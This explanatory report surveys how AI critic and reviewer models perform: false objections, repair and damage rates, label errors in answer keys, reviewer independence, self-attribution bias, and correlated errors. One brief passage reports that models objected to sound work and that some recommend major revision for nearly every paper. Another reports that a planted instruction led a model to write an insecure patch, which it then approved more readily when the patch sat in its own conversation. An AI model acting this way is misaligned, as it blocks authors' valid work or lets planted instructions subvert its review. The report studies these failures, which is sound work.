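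Claude Code, which could run programs, is a clearer case. With the one-sentence prompt, it read each astrophysics paper and replied without writing any scripts. It wrote and ran 21 scripts during the test when given the full instructions. It also found 61% of the errors instead of 29%, and its false flags fell from 7% to 3.5%.

In the main comparison, most systems had a false-flag rate below 10%. This rate is the share of flags that are false, unlike the false-alarm rate used so far, which is a share of papers. A reviewer can therefore object to every clean paper and still score well if its objections are fair. The rate can also rise when an author has fewer false objections to deal with. On clean machine-learning papers, the full instructions cut GPT-5.5's flags from 131 to 69 and its false flags from 12 to 9, which raised its false-flag rate from about 9% to 13%.

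Objections to mathematics were by far the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, adjudicators judged 30% of them false on astrophysics papers and 67% on machine-learning papers, compared with 3% of general objections. Half of all false objections were about mathematics. These rates come only from clean copies, and a larger share of the objections would be true in papers with more real errors. The same reviewers were often good at finding planted mathematical errors. GPT-5.5 with the full instructions found 76% of them in astrophysics and 91% in machine learning. An author should therefore read a mathematical objection closely but not change an equation based on the objection alone.

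The weakest part of the experiment is its method for deciding which flags were false. Software checked the mathematical flags with a module from the researchers' own reviewing system, which was one of the twelve competitors. For general objections, three models voted on whether each was a real issue, and their votes correlated only moderately (0.32 to 0.58). No person checked these decisions. The decisions about which planted errors a review had found are more trustworthy, because a human annotator agreed with 127 of the 132 checked, though all 132 came from one paper.

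The number of errors found is also a poor guide to whether they were material. The subtle general errors included typos such as "affect" for "effect". The next level, which was more serious, included contradictions between a paper's methods and its results, and references to evidence that the paper never presents. Reviewers found 54% of the subtle errors in astrophysics papers but only 41% of the more serious ones. In machine learning papers, they found 71% and 45%.

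### Model and human reviewers on the same papers

To compare how well reviewers find serious flaws, researchers need a list of each paper's actual flaws. In *PRISM*, Phan Phuoc Loc, Huynh La Viet and colleagues (2026) built such lists for 600 papers submitted to three machine-learning conferences. For each paper, a model collected every flaw that any human or automated reviewer had raised, checked each one against the manuscript, merged duplicates, and labelled the remaining flaws critical or minor. A reviewer's score was the share of the listed flaws that the reviewer had found.

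Two of the five automated systems found more of the critical flaws than human reviews, which found 31% on average. Reviewer2 found 64% and DeepReview found 35%, while the other three found between 20% and 25%. On a subset of 60 papers, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash found 69% with a single plain prompt, so a high score did not require a specialised system.

The human figure is for individual reviews, but conferences usually ask several people to review each paper. If three reviewers each found 31% of the critical flaws independently, together they would find about 67%, slightly more than Reviewer2. A fairer reading of the result is that one run of the best system finds about as many critical flaws as a small human panel.

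Even that may overstate how well Reviewer2 did. Each flaw judged valid enlarges the pool and lowers the score of every reviewer that missed it, which is reasonable if the flaws are real. But the checking model seldom rejected generic complaints, so one that would suit almost any paper could enter the pool as a verified flaw. The shares of invented flaws, about 3.6% for Reviewer2 and 16.2% for CycleReviewer (the highest of the systems), are therefore lower bounds.

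Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues had experts repeat the model's judgements on 30 papers. The experts agreed with the model 77% of the time on whether a flaw was valid. Agreement on severity was weaker, with a kappa of 0.35 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), so the distinction between critical and minor flaws is unclear. Still, Reviewer2 ranked first with each of the three models used as judge.

Authors also need to know how to fix a flaw. The judging model rated each comment from 0 to 2 on whether it proposed a solution. DeepReview averaged 0.78 and human reviewers 0.43. Reviewer2, which found the most critical flaws, averaged only 0.25, so it gave authors little help in fixing them.

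Human reviewers found a larger share of the pooled critical flaws in rejected papers than in accepted ones. None of the five automated systems showed a significant difference. Part of the difference for human reviewers is expected, because the conferences used those reviews to make their decisions. But the automated systems' result fits Hamroun's finding that some models recommend major revision for nearly every paper.

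### What becomes of a rejection

A correct objection has no effect if the author ignores it. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, 2026) compared two ways for groups of models to solve mathematics problems. In one, a dedicated reviewer sent criticism to the model doing the work. In the other, all the models discussed a shared answer and approved it together. The reviewer's warnings pointed to a real error 86% of the time, compared with 64% for criticism in the open discussion, yet the discussion group solved more problems. The reviewer's advice arrived separately from the answer and was easy to bypass, so its correct criticisms were much less likely to change the work that followed.

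An author model can also take the advice and still get the answer wrong. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) looked at cases where models changed their answers after debating other models or reviewing their own work. Between 53% and 94% of the new answers were wrong, depending on the model and the task. The models were mostly older, such as GPT-4.1, and the researchers switched off extended reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

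That range sounds worse than it is, because replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower accuracy. In debates over competition problems, 84% of GPT-4.1's changed answers were wrong, but its accuracy rose from 37% to 45%. A very small Llama model's accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 42% to 33%. To judge whether criticism helped, a researcher has to know the answer both before and after the change.

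Tanveer (2026) tracked both in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the author model, answered 100 olympiad problems and got 52 right. Three reviewers then read the same solutions and accepted or rejected each one, with a written critique. The reviewers were the author model itself, gpt-oss-20b (an open model from OpenAI), and Llama 3.1 8B, which could solve almost none of the problems. After a rejection, the author model saw the critique and had one chance to revise. Every problem had a numerical answer, so a program could do the marking.

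The same-model reviewer rejected 41 of the 48 wrong answers (85%) and 18 of the 52 right ones (35%), so its rejections had a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. gpt-oss rejected 27 of the wrong answers (56%) and one of the right ones (2%), for a ratio of about 29. If 20% of the answers had been wrong, a rejection by the same-model reviewer would have raised the chance of an error to 38%, and one by gpt-oss would have raised it to 88%.

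When the author model reviewed its own answers, its rejections were unreliable but its approvals were fairly reliable. The answers it accepted were wrong 17% of the time, compared with 29% for those gpt-oss accepted. gpt-oss had a higher threshold for rejecting answers, but that doesn't fully explain its advantage. It was also better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with a d′ of about 2.2 compared with about 1.4 for the author model.

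| Fate of the rejected answer | Same-model review | Review by gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and the revision was right (repair) | 9 | 12 |
| Wrong, and the revision was wrong in another way | 23 | 12 |
| Wrong, and the author kept it | 9 | 3 |
| Right, and the revision was wrong (damage) | 3 | 0 |
| Right, and the author kept it | 15 | 1 |
| All rejections | 59 | 28 |

When gpt-oss reviewed its answers, the author model finished with 64 right instead of 52. When it reviewed its own answers, it finished with 58. The gain from 52 to 58 and the difference between 58 and 64 could each be due to chance. Llama rejected only two answers. Both were wrong, but the author model kept them, so Llama's review changed nothing.

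The low number of damaged answers under same-model review understates how often the reviewer was wrong. The reviewer rejected a right answer in 18 cases. The author model gave the same answer again in 15 of them and changed to a wrong answer in the other three. In one of those three, the reviewer claimed that 17 sets of points could not produce 17 different circles, citing a real theorem about circles that did not settle the matter. The author model then changed its correct answer of 17 to 7.

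The ratio of 29 is much less certain than the ratio of 2.5 because it depends on a single false rejection. Two more would have cut it to about 10. An output limit also cut off 16% of gpt-oss's reviews and made them unreadable, and Tanveer counted these as acceptances. Doing so can only have lowered the hit rate, but it may also have hidden some false rejections. All the reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, so they may have missed errors in the early steps or objected to steps they couldn't see.

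The experiment also had only one author model and no condition in which that model tried again without criticism, so some of the 12 repairs might have happened anyway on a second attempt. gpt-oss differed from the author model in ability as well as in origin, so its better rejections do not show that coming from another developer makes a reviewer better. The next section covers experiments designed to separate the effects of ability and developer.

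### When acting on criticism does harm

Criticism can repair only work that is wrong, and can damage only work that is right. The effect of a critic on accuracy therefore depends on the base rate of flaws. If p is the share of answers that are wrong before review, then

change in accuracy = p × (share of wrong answers repaired) − (1 − p) × (share of right answers damaged)

With same-model review, the author model corrected 9 of 48 wrong answers (18.8%) and damaged 3 of 52 right ones (5.8%). Because 48% of the answers were wrong to begin with, review raised accuracy by 6 points. If only 10% had been wrong and the rates had stayed the same, review would have added 1.9 points and removed 5.2, lowering accuracy by 3.3 points. At these rates, the gains and losses cancel when about 24% of the answers are wrong.

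So a team can add a reviewing step, measure a real improvement, and later find that the same step makes its work worse because the author model has improved. The rates would probably change too. A stronger author model makes mistakes mainly on harder problems, and those mistakes may be harder to repair, which would push the break-even point above 24%.

How readily the author model changes its answers also matters. If it had changed its answer after all 18 false rejections, it would have lost 18 right answers and gained 9, ending with 43 instead of 52, and the break-even point would have been 65%. With this reviewer, the author model's resistance to criticism saved 15 right answers, although developers often want an author model to take criticism seriously.

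gpt-oss caused no damage, so by the raw figures its criticism helps at any base rate. But no damage in 52 right answers is compatible with a true damage rate of up to about 6%. At that rate its criticism would start to do harm once fewer than about 18% of the answers were wrong.

The formula gives repaired and damaged answers equal weight, which suits an olympiad but not every kind of work. An online shop might consider a newly broken checkout page twice as bad as an old bug it already tolerates. Counting each damaged answer twice raises the break-even point for same-model review from 24% to 38%. Having a person or a test check objections before anyone acts on them lowers the break-even point, because the check prevents damage while keeping most of the repairs.

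### Flaws that nobody had noticed

An objection is most valuable when it reveals a flaw that everyone else has missed. In a test with an answer key, such an objection counts as a false alarm, because the key lists the work as sound.

McAleese and colleagues saw signs of this when they ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a human rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique, and 24% of the time said the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When people re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received a similarly low rating.

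The gap between 24% and 6% does not measure only the value of the critiques. The critic selected the answers in the 24% group, which may have been worse to begin with. Fluent critiques could also have convinced some raters of flaws that weren't there. But unless that happened very often, the critic found real flaws in work that a person had passed, and a test using the original ratings would have counted each one as an error by the critic.

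Experts' answer keys have the same problem. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, with solutions, from specialists in each area. They first thought OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had got several wrong. When they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and each corrected solution matched the model's. Astra finished with 49 of the 50 right.

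Astra was solving problems rather than reviewing anyone's work, but its answers served as objections because each one gave a specialist reason to think a solution might be wrong. It also raised false objections when it worked without web access, dismissing two solvable problems as impossible. A specialist therefore had good reason to check each disagreement, but not to assume that the model was right.

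When a strong model appears to fail a question, the fault can often lie in the question or its marking. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently got wrong on every attempt. In three sets drawn from public sources, 148 of the 152 apparent failures came from faults in the question, the reference solution or the marking program. In one case the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), and the program marked it wrong because the key had the equivalent expression √6P/18. The 152 cases are not a random sample, so most keys are not this bad. But if researchers tested critics against such marks, a critic that accepted the model's correct answer would be counted as missing an error.

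The effect on a critic's measured false-alarm rate is easy to work out. If a share e of the works labelled sound have a real flaw, and the critic catches these at its usual hit rate, then

measured false-alarm rate = (1 − e) × true false-alarm rate + e × hit rate

Labelling errors lower the measured performance of good critics the most. If a critic rejects 95% of flawed works and 2% of sound ones, but 6% of the works labelled sound are actually flawed (about the share of mathematics papers with a major counterexample, according to Gehrunger's figures), its measured false-alarm rate is 7.6%. The likelihood ratio of a rejection then appears to be about 13 instead of 48. For a critic that rejects half of all sound work, the same errors lower the ratio only from 1.9 to 1.8. In Mahmud's hardware test, for instance, the mislabelled module hurt Claude Haiku's score far more than GPT-4.1 mini's.

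Correcting labels by re-examining only the false alarms favours the critic. Each correction can remove a false alarm, but a flaw that the critic missed in a work labelled "sound" stays hidden because nobody re-examines that work. For example, if Astra and a specialist had made the same mistake, their answers would have matched and the problem would have counted as solved. Researchers who correct their labels this way also need to re-examine a random sample of the works that the critic accepted.

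## What makes a reviewer independent

A critic can also approve an author model's work because both models make the same mistake. The more likely this is, the less the critic's approval should reassure anyone.

### Independent errors

Suppose two reviewers, A and B, check the same functions. Their errors are independent if, for someone who already knows whether a function is flawed, learning that A got it wrong gives no information about whether B did. For flawed work, F, this means

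P(A and B both err | F) = P(A errs | F) × P(B errs | F)

and the same equation must hold for sound work. The neutral reviewer in the earlier example missed 30% of flawed functions. Two independent reviewers of that quality would both miss 9% of them, but a reviewer and its exact copy would both miss 30%.

The definition holds the state of the work fixed because good reviewers tend to agree by responding to the same bugs. If 20% of functions have bugs, the neutral reviewer rejects 22% of all functions. Two independent neutral reviewers would both reject 10.6% of functions, compared with about 5% if each rejected at random at the same rate. Their agreement is strong evidence of a bug. Each rejection has a likelihood ratio of 7, and because the reviewers are independent, a reader can multiply the two ratios to get 49, which raises the chance of a bug from 20% to 92%. If the second reviewer is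 a copy of the first, its rejection adds nothing, and the chance stays at the 64% given by the first rejection alone.

Reviewers who have never been in contact can still fail this test, because some bugs are harder than others and both reviewers tend to miss the hard ones. Suppose half the bugs are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer catches 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones. Each catches 70% overall, but together they miss about 15% of bugs, instead of the 9% they would miss if their errors were independent.

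The author's errors are the flaws under review, so a critic is independent of the author if it misses those flaws no more often than equally difficult flaws by anyone else. For example, a critic that misses 30% of bugs by unrelated programmers but 60% of equally difficult bugs by its own model is not independent of that model.

### Six precautions

People call several precautions "independence", but none of them guarantees that a reviewer's errors will be independent of the author's. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) lists four: the reviewer has not seen the conversation that produced the work, has no memory of earlier reviews, is not subordinate to the author, or is a different model. Using a reviewer from a different developer and giving it a different source of evidence are worth treating as separate precautions. In the earlier example, a shop records a zero when a customer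 leaves no rating, and the author model includes those zeros in the average.

| Precaution | What it prevents | How the critic can still miss the zeros |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation | The critic follows the author's earlier reasoning | The same model reads "average of the ratings" the same way again |
| No sight of earlier reviews | The critic repeats another reviewer's opinion | Every reviewer trusts a comment in the code that calls the data clean |
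| No subordinate role | The critic defers to the author | The critic is free to object but never thinks of missing ratings |
| Different model | Author and critic are copies | Both models learned from public code that averages every list this way |
| Different developer | Both models went through the same company's training | The specification never mentions missing ratings |
| Different source of evidence | Both models rely on reading the code | The test data include no customer who left no rating |

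A different source of evidence has an advantage over other kinds of independence because it can give the critic a fact the author never had. If the critic runs the function on the shop's real records, it may see an average outside the one-to-five rating scale, even if it reads the specification exactly as the author did.

### Reviewing in the same conversation

None of these precautions are in place when a model reviews its own answer in the same conversation. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer, and then answer again using the review. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 41.8%.

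Earlier studies had reported gains from the same procedure because they used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so a model could never change a right answer to a wrong one. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the arithmetic questions rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

They also had three copies of GPT-3.5 read one another's answers and debate them. The debate reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses in total, lower than the 88.2% reached by a majority vote among nine separate answers.

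These experiments did not include a review of the same answers in a new conversation, so they can't show how much of the damage came from reviewing them in the original one. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) isolated that factor by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Fourteen models without extended reasoning reached the right answer 64.5% less often, on average, when the error was in their own answer. The models evidently had the knowledge to correct the error but didn't use it.

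Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this gap by 89%. Tsui attributes the gap to training examples, which rarely show a model correcting itself halfway through an answer. Models trained to reason at length had little or no gap, and some did better on errors in their own answers. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that many openly available models, including some without such training, corrected errors inserted into their reasoning. The blanket claim in the 2023 title is therefore out of date.

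But inserted errors differ from the mistakes a model makes on its own. When Tsui presented models' own mistakes as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A new conversation can remove a model's bias against correcting itself, but the model still won't have any knowledge it lacked before.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) measured how sharing a conversation affects a model's judgement of its own code. Models wrote patches for real software issues, then rated how likely each patch was to be correct. In a new conversation, 99% of the time they rated a patch that passed its tests above one that failed. The figure fell to 92% when the model rated the patch in a later turn of the original conversation, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, sensitivity (d′) fell from 3.3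 to 2.0 and 1.7, so the models were worse at telling good patches from bad ones, not just more lenient.

Most of the change came from higher ratings for wrong code. In another test, sharing the conversation made a model five times as likely to approve an insecure patch that a planted instruction had led it to write. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch made little difference, usually less than half a point out of ten. More reasoning did not reliably help. Tsui's result was different, perhaps because the models in that study were looking at errors somebody else had inserted.

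The bias was much weaker when Khullar and colleagues placed another model's code in the conversation as if the reviewer had written it. A developer who tests a self-reviewing model on a fixed set of examples will therefore overestimate how well it reviews its own work. Moving the work into a new conversation is an easy way to avoid the bias.

### Favouritism or shared ignorance

Starting a new conversation may not make a reviewer independent if the model recognises and prefers its own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that GPT-4 could recognise its own news summaries, and that models better at recognising their own work also favoured it more. This preference isn't necessarily a bias, though, because a strong model's summary may be the better one.

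Later researchers looked only at cases where the judge's own answer was the worse of two. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) added another control by replacing the judge's bad answer with a similarly bad one from a different model and measuring how often the judge preferred that one. On average, one small Qwen model gave its own worse answers a 37.6% chance of being better, only 4.9 points more than it gave another model's worse answers.

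About half of the earlier results that Roytburg and colleagues re-examined lost their statistical significance with this control. Much of what had looked like self-preference was a judge being unsure about a question it had got wrong itself. Some favouritism remained, including 22.9 of the original 43.5 points for a small Gemma model.

That is reassuring about bias, but it doesn't establish independence. A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise a wrong solution to it, whoever wrote the solution. If so, a reviewer that is the same model as the author will be weakest on the questions the author gets wrong, even if it doesn't favour its own work. Removing names and rewording the text would not help with this, but using a reviewer that can solve different problems might.

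### Song's comparison of one model and two

Song tested whether a different model finds errors that a second review by the same model would miss. According to the run logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, it then planted five errors in each, 150 in all, ranging from wrong facts to missing functions. Song ran each of ten kinds of review three times on every piece, for a total of 900 sessions.

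Claude reviewed the work in four ways, and three outside models each reviewed it with and without the request that had produced it. A program decided whether each finding matched a planted error. In the table, precision is the share of findings that matched, and F1 is a single score that combines precision with the share of planted errors found.

| Reviewer | Errors found | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
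| GPT-5.4, with the request | 38.4% | 28.6% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4, work only | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, work only | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude, new session, work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Claude, original conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, work only | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the request | 24.9% | 30.6% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the request | 20.0% | 35.1% | 24.0% |
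| Claude, new session, with the request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Claude, second pass in one conversation | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

Only the second pass, in which Claude reviewed the same work again, differed significantly from Claude's review in a new session. GPT-5.4's lead could be due to chance. Flash, the cheapest outside model, did no better than Claude, so coming from another developer was not an advantage by itself.

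A new session also made little difference to Claude. This need not contradict Khullar and colleagues, who found that the bias mostly disappears when the model did not make the mistakes in the conversation under review. Claude had planted these errors on purpose in other sessions. Because the errors were deliberate, the experiment also can't show whether Claude as a reviewer has the same blind spots as Claude as an author, since a model can deliberately plant only errors that it can recognize.

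A Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review together matched more errors than two Claude reviews did. In the first run, Claude in a new session matched 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 matched 64, both without the original request. They had 35 errors in common, so together they matched 85 (56.7%). Two Claude reviews together matched 64 (42.7%). The difference of 14 percentage points is statistically significant (p = 0.006 after correction for multiple comparisons).

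If the two reviewers had been independent, the expected share found by at least one of them would have been

0.373 + 0.427 − 0.373 × 0.427 = 0.641

or about 96 errors instead of 85. They would have had about 24 errors in common instead of 35, and both would have missed 54 instead of 65. GPT-5.4 therefore added a good deal to Claude's review but less than an independent reviewer of its quality would have. Song repeated the calculation within each piece of work, in case some pieces simply had easier errors, and the total still fell short. Differences among the errors within a piece may explain part of the rest. Claude found 48% of the factual errors but only 19% of the missing functions.

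Some of the 14 points also come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer than Claude, not from its being a different model. GPT-5.4 matched 64 errors, while Claude's other two runs matched 37 and 29, so a second Claude review had less to add, whatever the overlap. A fairer comparison is between the mixed pair and two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 29 pieces where all the sessions worked, the mixed pair matched 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 76, a difference small enough to be chance. A team could have gained most of the benefit by running GPT-5.4 twice instead of pairing it with Claude.

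Some evidence suggests that the models looked for different things. Two Claude sessions both found 52% of the errors that either found, compared with 46% for Claude and GPT-5.4 and 37% for Claude and Flash. These figures are only suggestive, because overlap also falls when one reviewer finds fewer errors. On tutorials, all six outside conditions scored above all four Claude conditions, but on code, Claude's new session scored highest. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

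An outside model also introduces its own mistakes. Song attributed 9.4% of the outside models' unmatched findings to the reviewer's ignorance, most often a claim that a real tool or feature did not exist. Song classified the findings by keyword search and nobody checked the results, but the problem is plausible when an older model reviews a tutorial about recent software.

The experiment has serious weaknesses, most of which Song acknowledges. Song worked alone, and a Claude session copied Claude's reviews into files without keeping the original output. Song discarded one run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. The remaining Claude records are unverified. The matching program could credit a finding just for naming the right line. It also compared keywords with Korean descriptions, although 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in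 English, and this language mismatch may have made Claude look worse than it was. The first run produced the best result of any combination. Mixed pairs from other runs matched as little as 44.7%, and pairs of Claude reviews as little as 30.0%.

The main problem is that GPT-5.4 may be a better reviewer as well as a different model. Tanveer's comparison has the same problem. Song tried a similar analysis on older public data and found that replacing a second same-model review with one by Claude 3 Opus changed the share of errors found by only half a percentage point. The GPT-5.4 experiment supports the conclusion that a strong outside reviewer was a better second reviewer than another copy of Claude, but it can't separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a better reviewer.

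### A critic that remembers and one that doesn't

Song found little benefit from a new session, but a proof-writing system that ran for many rounds gives more reason to use one. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one instance of GPT-5.5 Pro writes a proof and another criticises it. The critic can normally see its earlier reviews, so it can check whether the author has dealt with each objection. Every three rounds, the system replaces it with a fresh critic. If a critic that has seen earlier reviews accepts a proof, a fresh critic must also accept it before the system submits it.

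The system took part in FirstProof, a challenge with ten research problems, and expert referees judged six of its solutions correct with at most minor revisions. On the tenth problem, the critic with a history accepted seven successive drafts, while a fresh critic rejected all of them. The referees later found the solution incomplete, so the fresh critic was right.

A critic that has requested five repairs may stop looking for other problems once they are made. A fresh critic has no earlier list to check against. But the two critics also had different instructions and material. The fresh critic was told to do a strict paragraph-by-paragraph audit and find "any" issue. The other was told to say which of its old concerns the revision addressed, and it also saw the author's comments on the draft. The fresh critic may therefore have been right because it was harsher, rather than because it was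 fresh. The seven drafts were also all of one proof, so they are closer to one observation than to seven.

The fresh critic was too lenient on one of the other problems and too strict on another. On the eighth problem, the system submitted a wrong proof that depended on a technical claim none of its cited sources supported. On the third, the critic rejected every version of a solution that the referees considered correct apart from minor revisions.

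Schmitt and colleagues later used the same model to review the wrong proof. Given only the submission, it flagged the weak passage but recommended minor revisions. Given a human solution as well, it recommended major revisions, and after reading the referees' reports it agreed that the central claim was unproved. A wrong answer is easier to reject after reading the right one, so these results don't measure the model's skill as a reviewer. They do show that the fresh conversation had failed to provide evidence from outside the model.

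A fresh critic also can't easily catch a misreading it shares with the author. Before the challenge, mathematicians assessed the system's answers to 21 of their own open problems. In two cases, the system had correctly solved an easier problem than the one they meant. The critic misread those problems the same way, so it found nothing to object to.

### Assigned and sincere disagreement

Another way to get a dissenting opinion is to assign somebody to disagree. In 1587 the Catholic Church created the office of devil's advocate to argue against candidates for sainthood, and managers have since borrowed the idea. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist, tested whether assigned disagreement works as well as real disagreement. Her account in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes two experiments.

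In the earlier experiment, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and used computers to discuss how much to pay the victim of an injury. All of them favoured a low sum. Each then read messages, supposedly from the others, that the researchers had written in advance. In some groups, one member argued for a high sum. Some participants believed this was the member's real opinion, and others believed the experimenter had asked the member to argue for it. The arguments were identical in both cases.

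Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who believed they had faced a real dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts defending their original position.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group either did not know the advocate's own opinion, knew it was the opposite of the assigned one, or knew it was the same. In every condition, an accomplice typed the dissent from the same script. After eight rounds of discussion about a management problem, participants suggested as many solutions as they could. They produced more and better solutions after sincere dissent than after any kind of devil's advocacy, and the kind of advocate made no difference.

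The odds rule explains part of this, since arguing for an assigned conclusion is not evidence that the conclusion is true. But it can't explain why an advocate who everyone knew believed the assigned position had no more effect than the others. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone playing a part because they can't hope to change that person's mind.

The sincere dissenters were also acting, so the experiments measured how apparent sincerity affected an audience. They do not show that sincere dissenters think of better arguments, and they measured the number of ideas, not whether groups reached the right decision. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey studied real disagreement. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three whose members either all favoured the same option at the start or disagreed. The groups that disagreed were less inclined to look only for information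 that supported their preferred option, and real disagreement reduced this tendency more than appointing a devil's advocate did.

A critic model's objection comes closest to sincere dissent when the model was free to approve. The "devil" agent in *RedDebate* (2025), a system in which models debate to make their answers safer, is at the other extreme. It is prompted to disagree with the other models "regardless of their correctness" and to keep opposing them even if they improve their answers. By design, it is as likely to disagree with a right answer as with a wrong one (a likelihood ratio of 1), so the fact that it disagrees is not evidence that an answer is wrong.

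Models don't always keep to the roles they are assigned. *When Roles Fail* (2026), a study of models that analyse political statements, found that a model told to defend a statement gave up that role when a single fact contradicted the statement. But a model told to criticise kept to its role 78% of the time even when the facts were against it. If that pattern holds for reviews of code or proofs, developers can't rely on a model told to criticise to stop objecting when the work is sound.

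Using a model as devil's advocate avoids some of the problems people have in that role. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) points out that people argue poorly for positions they do not hold, and that colleagues may come to dislike them for it. It cites an experiment in which a model playing the role improved a group's risk predictions under some conditions.

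## How much shared errors reduce the value of a second reviewer

A second reviewer helps only when it finds a flaw the first one missed. How often that happens depends on how many flaws each reviewer misses and how often they miss the same ones.

### From two reviewers to a panel

Suppose two reviewers each miss a share p of flawed functions. If their errors were independent, both would miss p² of them. The error correlation, written φ, compares the actual share of joint misses with that figure:

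φ = [P(both miss) − p²] / [p × (1 − p)]

The top of the fraction is the excess of joint misses over the independent level. The bottom is the largest that excess can be, which happens when the reviewers always miss the same functions. So φ is 0 for independent reviewers and 1 for a reviewer and its exact copy. Rearranging gives

P(both miss) = p² + φ × p × (1 − p)

If each reviewer misses 20% of bugs and the correlation between their misses (φ) is 0.39, the value one study of model judges found, they both miss about 10% of bugs (0.04 + 0.39 × 0.16). Adding the second reviewer then cuts the missed bugs from 20% to about 10%, instead of to the 4% expected if their misses were independent. The second reviewer misses about half of the bugs that got past the first.

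For a panel of n reviewers with the same error rate and the same correlation between every pair, the effective number of reviewers is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × φ)

The formula is based on how much the panel's average error varies from item to item. If one reviewer's error has variance v, the average over n independent reviewers has variance v/n. A correlation of φ between reviewers' errors raises that to v × (1 + (n − 1)φ) / n. The effective number of reviewers is the size of the independent panel that would have the same variance. With φ at 0.39, two reviewers are worth 1.4 independent ones, five are worth 2.0 and nine are worth 2.2. Adding more reviewers can never raise the effective number above 1/φ, or about 2.6 in this case.

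### Why strangers make the same mistakes

Engineers worked on this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. Its advocates assumed that programs written separately would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this is generally false even when the teams never communicate.

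Their model needs only one ingredient. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all the programmers one might hire whose program would fail on x. Two programmers picked at random will both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If two reviewers failed independently, the probability that both fail on an input would be the square of their average failure probability. The actual probability adds the variance in failure probability across inputs, so joint failures are more common than they would be under independence unless every input is equally hard.

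The same reasoning applies to reviewers. Suppose 80% of bugs are easy and each reviewer misses 7.5% of them, while the other 20% are hard and each reviewer misses 70% of them. Each reviewer then misses 20% of bugs overall. If their misses are independent within each group, both reviewers miss 10.25% of bugs (0.8 × 0.075² + 0.2 × 0.7²), which gives a correlation (φ) of 0.39. Differences in difficulty alone can therefore produce as much correlation as the study of model judges found.

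The effective number describes the panel's average, so it is only a rough guide when a single objection is enough to stop a release. In this example, only 0.8% of bugs would get past all nine reviewers, whereas about 3% would get past 2.2 independent reviewers.

Majority voting does much worse with the same reviewers. A majority of three misses 17% of bugs and a majority of nine misses 18%, because most reviewers miss each hard bug and a larger panel outvotes the few who catch it. Eckhardt and Lee likewise found that adding versions to a majority-voting software system can eventually make it less reliable if more than half of all programs would fail on some inputs.

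They also worked through a less extreme case, with an invented spread of difficulty in which the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. Voting among five versions cut failures about a hundredfold, but would have cut them more than a hundred thousandfold if the versions had failed independently.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, a 1986 journal paper. Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

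Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. The expected number would be 127 if the programs failed independently, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post on the experiment. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

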